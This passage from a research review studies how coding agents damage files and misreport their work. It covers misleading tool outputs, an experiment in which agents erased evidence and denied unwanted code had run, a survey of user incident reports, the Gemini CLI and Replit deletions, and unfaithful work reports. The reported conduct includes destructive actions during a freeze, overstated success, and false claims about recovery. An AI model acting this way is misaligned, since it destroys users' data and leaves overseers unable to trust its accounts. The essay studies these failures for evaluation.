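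That trade-off did not appear in every setting. For a 3-billion-parameter model allowed one query per question, keeping $\alpha$ at 0.1 throughout raised the share of errors caught from 26.3% to 30.2%, and nearly all of the model's warnings were right. All the models were small by current standards. Also, a query result does not always show whether the query was correct, so the models may not have had enough information to detect some of the errors.

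The tool may also describe the environment badly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) investigated a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. When an agent searched for documents from 1920, the tool returned at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive contained 4,772 from that year. Another tool's output said it had searched the full text of a document when it had stopped after a million characters.

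Jeffries had three current models answer questions using real results from these tools, each presented in its original misleading version and in one that stated the limits. Where the original overstated how much text the tool had searched, the share of answers with unsupported claims fell from 100% to 8% with the clearer version. Where the original left out the total number of matches, the share fell from 62% to zero. Some clearer versions also included instructions on how to treat the limits, so the added facts may not explain all of the improvement.

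Reviewers depended just as much on the wording. Three models each judged 30 false answers, accepting every one when shown the misleading output and rejecting every one when shown the clear output. Their verdicts also depended on the question they were asked. In a further test on 46 false answers written by agents, reviewers who received the missing facts still accepted 61% when asked whether the evidence supported the answer, but none when asked whether the answer was correct.

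Some errors persisted despite clear wording. The archive numbered its documents and its page scans separately, and almost every document number matched the number of an unrelated scan. When users asked for a scan number that the tool had not supplied, agents gave an unsupported answer 94% of the time, usually the document number, even when it was labeled as a document number.

A directory listing can mislead in the same way as the archive's search. Suppose the src folder in the "make clean" project had 50 files and the listing tool showed the first 20 in alphabetical order under the heading "20 files". The listing would omit utils.c whether or not the file still existed, and the agent could not tell from the output that it had seen less than half of the folder.

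### Evidence that has gone

A fresh look shows the current state of the environment, which the agent may have changed since the damage occurred. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, measured how often traces of an unwanted event survived to the end of a run. They gave 15 models a routine data task in a folder where ordinary work could trigger unwanted code in one file. The code was harmless and only created a marker file. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files.

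The code ran in 62 of 90 runs. In 10 of those, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker by the end, so inspecting the final files would not have reliably shown that the code had run. An agent can do this without meaning to conceal anything. One of them saved its summary of the task over the marker. The opposite error is also possible, because in another run the code never executed but the agent wrote its own report where the marker would have been.

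Only 13 of the agents' 62 final reports mentioned the problem. In three of those, the agent denied that the code had run, although the monitor had recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times. In 59 of the 62 runs, the agent had displayed the contents of the file before the code first ran, so most of these agents had seen the danger and either failed to recognise it or failed to avoid it.

Comparing the folder before and after the run would not fully solve this problem, because a file that the agent creates and later deletes appears in neither copy. A continuous log that the agent cannot edit would record both the creation and the deletion. Yang and colleagues used such a log to tell a run in which nothing had happened from one in which the traces had disappeared.

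### What the checks were aimed at

Almost all the checks in these experiments concerned the result the user had asked for. Luo and colleagues counted an action as a check only if it produced evidence about a requirement of the task, so the 99.53% does not measure how often agents looked for changes elsewhere. An agent that looked only at the build folder after "make clean" would count as having checked its work. If the grader also looked only there, the run would be counted among the 29 correct solutions with a clean check.

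The rule that made Gemini read its files back covers only the path it had just written. The reviewers of software changes had to judge whether a change completed its task, and agents were only asked for information in the table and archive experiments. The marker file is the exception because nobody had requested it, and in that case most agents left the event out of their reports.

The 61.43% therefore does not measure how often agents find collateral damage by looking again. That rate could well be lower, since no task requirement points to an unexpected deletion.

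Training might help. In one method that Luo and colleagues tried, a small model works on a task until it has a complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment, checks the work and repairs it. The small model learns only from the stronger model's part. The stronger model's instructions include checking for side effects by identifying files, settings and services that must stay unchanged and confirming that they have.

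This training raised the accuracy of three Qwen models on TerminalBench by 9.7 to 16.9 points, compared with 1.1 to 8.6 points for training on complete runs by the stronger model. The small models apparently learned more from seeing mistakes like their own corrected than from seeing work that was good from the start.

It is unknown whether the agents also learned to look for damage, because the official grader both selected the training examples and measured the results. The replay method could answer this question with little extra work. Each replay starts from a fresh environment, so the researchers could save a copy of that environment first, compare it with the environment after the agent's last command, and count how many of the unrequested changes the agent had found.

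## Reports of damage from everyday use

Few people back up their files before every agent run, so most of what is known about damage outside the laboratory comes from users who noticed and reported it. Their accounts describe how agents lose data on real machines, but not how often this happens.

### A survey of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues, who built YoloFS, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of security flaws (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

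The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They developed the other labels by analysing 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, which also provided a check on the first 100, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The table covers the incidents and exploits, and each row excludes reports where the answer was unknown.

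| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened: 68%. Recognised the harm and apologised: 21%. Made false statements about it: 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately: 83%. Later: 10%. Never: 8% |
| Could the user recover the loss? | Easily: 31%. With substantial effort: 29%. Only partly: 17%. Not at all: 23% |

Permanent or partial loss occurred in 40% of the reports with a known outcome. In one report, the agent erased a file and immediately announced that no problems had occurred. Other false statements include fake test results and invented recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, but an agent that hasn't checked the state of the environment can also say something false by mistake.

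The survey does not separate damage that was visible in the transcript from damage that wasn't, so we can't conclude from the 68% that rereading would have failed. One agent deleted the user's home directory when trying to delete a file named "~", because the command line treats an unescaped "~" as shorthand for that directory. A reviewer who knows this rule could find the mistake from the command alone. Such cases may be common, since in 130 of the 290 reports the model chose an action that did not match what the user wanted.

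People who approve commands in advance have a problem similar to that of transcript reviewers. In 31 reports, the approval request was uninformative, often because it showed the command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had turned on automatic approval. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code's users can choose which actions need permission, but some programmers let it make more decisions on its own, partly to save time.

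### Which failures people post about

These percentages are not rates for ordinary use, because people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a misplaced file. They also have little reason to report a mistake that the agent noticed and repaired.

User reports can distort the figures on how agents react to accidental deletions, because users don't report deletions that an agent quietly repaired. In an invented example, agents accidentally delete something in 1,000 runs, notice 800 of the deletions and repair 750 of those. Users are left with 250 losses, 200 of which the agent never noticed. If each of these users is equally likely to post, 80% of the reports will describe an agent that didn't notice the deletion, although agents missed only 20% of all deletions.

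The 83% of users who noticed immediately are also a selected group, since users who never notice a loss can't report it. The 8% who remained unaware are included only because security researchers reported their cases, typically ones in which an agent silently leaked passwords or keys. The survey contains 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, but these counts don't show which product is safer, because they also depend on how many people use each product and where they report bugs.

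### The missing folder in Gemini CLI

Individual cases give more detail about what the agent believed at each step. In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on a Windows computer. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells the case from Gupta's own account:

1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".
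2. The agent replied that it could not rename the folder from inside. It proposed creating the new folder and moving the files there.
3. It ran the command to create the folder. The folder never appeared, but the agent continued as if it had.
4. It ran commands to move everything to the new folder's address.
5. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the changes. The agent searched for the files, failed to find them, and told him that it had lost his data.

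The agent should have listed the parent folder between steps 3 and 4, while all the files were still in place. The listing would have shown that the new folder did not exist. Gupta's analysis also identifies this missing check.

The agent might have been unable to get the listing, however. In its final message, it said that its security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be outside it. Even if it had been refused, it would have learned that it couldn't confirm that the folder existed, which was a good reason not to move the files.

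What happened to the files is less certain. According to Gupta, the Windows "move" command treats a destination that doesn't exist as a new file name. Each file would then have taken the same name and overwritten the previous one, leaving only the last. News coverage, including a Mashable report summarised on Slashdot, repeated this explanation. Google did not respond to Mashable's request for comment.

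But Gupta also wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the command works and had used AI to help write the explanation. Programmers disputed it in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage. One pointed out that Windows does not allow several files to be moved to a single file name and prints an error. Another noted that overwriting would have left behind a file called "anuraag_xyz project", which did not appear in the session's output. The discussion did not settle whether the files were overwritten. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to Gupta's bug report, which has a record of the session attached. The accounts agree that the agent relied on a folder that didn't exist and lost track of the files, but overwriting is only one possible explanation.

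### The Replit database that could be restored

In the same month, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, posted updates while building an app with an agent from Replit, an online service for making software. Fortune (2025) reports from those posts that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was not supposed to change anything. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

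According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent's explanation in screenshots that Lemkin shared was that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database and assumed that its change would be safe. A model's later account of why it did something is weak evidence of the real cause. If this account is accurate, the agent had looked at the database and drawn the wrong conclusion, so it needed a second query to find out why the database seemed empty.

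A clearer opportunity came after the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that it had "destroyed all database versions", according to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*, which summarises an article in The Register. Lemkin wrote that the change could not be rolled back, and Analytics India Magazine reported this as fact, but the rollback worked. Besides Lemkin's own account, an article based on an interview with Replit's chief executive, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, states that the company recovered the data.

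Replit's guide should have cast doubt on the agent's claim. According to a passage quoted by The Stack, users can return an app to an earlier checkpoint, which also reverses database changes. The passage refers to the development environment, so it may leave open whether this works for a live database. If the agent had looked up the available checkpoints, it would have found that earlier versions still existed. The deletion had already happened, but Lemkin would have known that the data might be recoverable.

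*CRITICAL BUG*, a forum post by a user of Google's programming tool Antigravity, describes a similar confusion about recovery after an agent reportedly wiped a whole hard drive. The agent called the damage irreparable, but said in the same message that the files were probably still on the disk and that special software or an online backup might restore them. This case is much less well documented than the other two because it rests on the user's post alone.

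### What a single case can establish

The Gemini and Replit cases are good evidence that agents act on false beliefs about files and databases during ordinary work, without a researcher planting a fault. Such a belief can arise from a command whose success was not confirmed, as in the Gemini case, or from an untested claim about backups, as in the Replit case.

These reports can't show that another look would have prevented the damage. If the Gemini agent had seen that the folder was missing, it might have created the folder properly or tried another faulty command. Claude Code sometimes accepted the damage even when YoloFS gave it a full list of changes. An experiment can compare runs with and without the extra information, but Gupta's files were lost in a single run, with no matching run in which the agent checked first.

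### Work reports compared with the record

A random sample of sessions gives a better idea of frequency than a collection of complaints. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 randomly selected sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. The researchers took one of the agent's reports on its work from each session, and 435 reports remained after exclusions. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool outputs, and another verified the result.

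They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one such claim, and 57 contained three or more. This category is broader than the false successes Advani counted, because a report on a finished task can still get a detail wrong.

This sample is also biased, because it includes only programmers who worked on public projects and agreed to publish their logs, and it may be missing sessions whose results they abandoned. But errors counted even if nobody noticed or complained about them, so 37.24% is much closer to the rate in ordinary use than any figure in the survey of 290 reports.

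To find out what kinds of claims agents get wrong, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then corrected or admitted were wrong. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent announced "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
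| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 unfinished to-do items when the folder contained 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a possible cause of silent audio as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as healthy, but the check had examined the old one |

One agent overstated its success after a narrow test. It was trying to stop a plugin from hanging at startup in OpenCode, a programming tool. It rebuilt the plugin and tested it separately, with a mock client in place of OpenCode's real services. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally. The user tried it immediately, and it still hung. The test result was correct, but the agent needed to start the plugin in OpenCode before reporting to find out whether the hang was fixed.

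In the case of the misdirected changes, the agent combined two sets of code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. It had not checked the pull request (a proposal to add code to a project) that the user wanted to update, which drew on a different copy of the code. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent then inspected the pull request, found that its contents had not changed, and eventually uploaded the work to the right copy. This time it checked the pull request before finishing. Checking it before writing "Done" the first time would have revealed the mistake, although it's unclear whether the agent would have understood what it saw without the user's complaint.

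Such errors can be time-consuming to sort out. Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time, and a tenth of cases took more than half an hour.

The researchers also tested how many unfaithful claims a model could find by reading the session record. Their detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, breaks a report into claims and compares each with the record, using the categories above as a guide. On 2,356 claims from the random sample, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Both versions did far better than the reviewers in Advani's experiments, but they used a newer model and had an easier task, since they only had to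 decide whether the record supported a claim, not whether a database was in the right state.

The human labels came from the same records, so neither the 37.24% nor the detector's scores cover damage that the records don't show. The researchers also accepted agents' claims about the normal effects of a command if the command had succeeded. One agent, for example, reported that installing a package had created a certain file, and the researchers accepted this although the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. By that standard, the closing message of the "make clean" run would count as faithful, and the loss of src/utils.c would not be counted.
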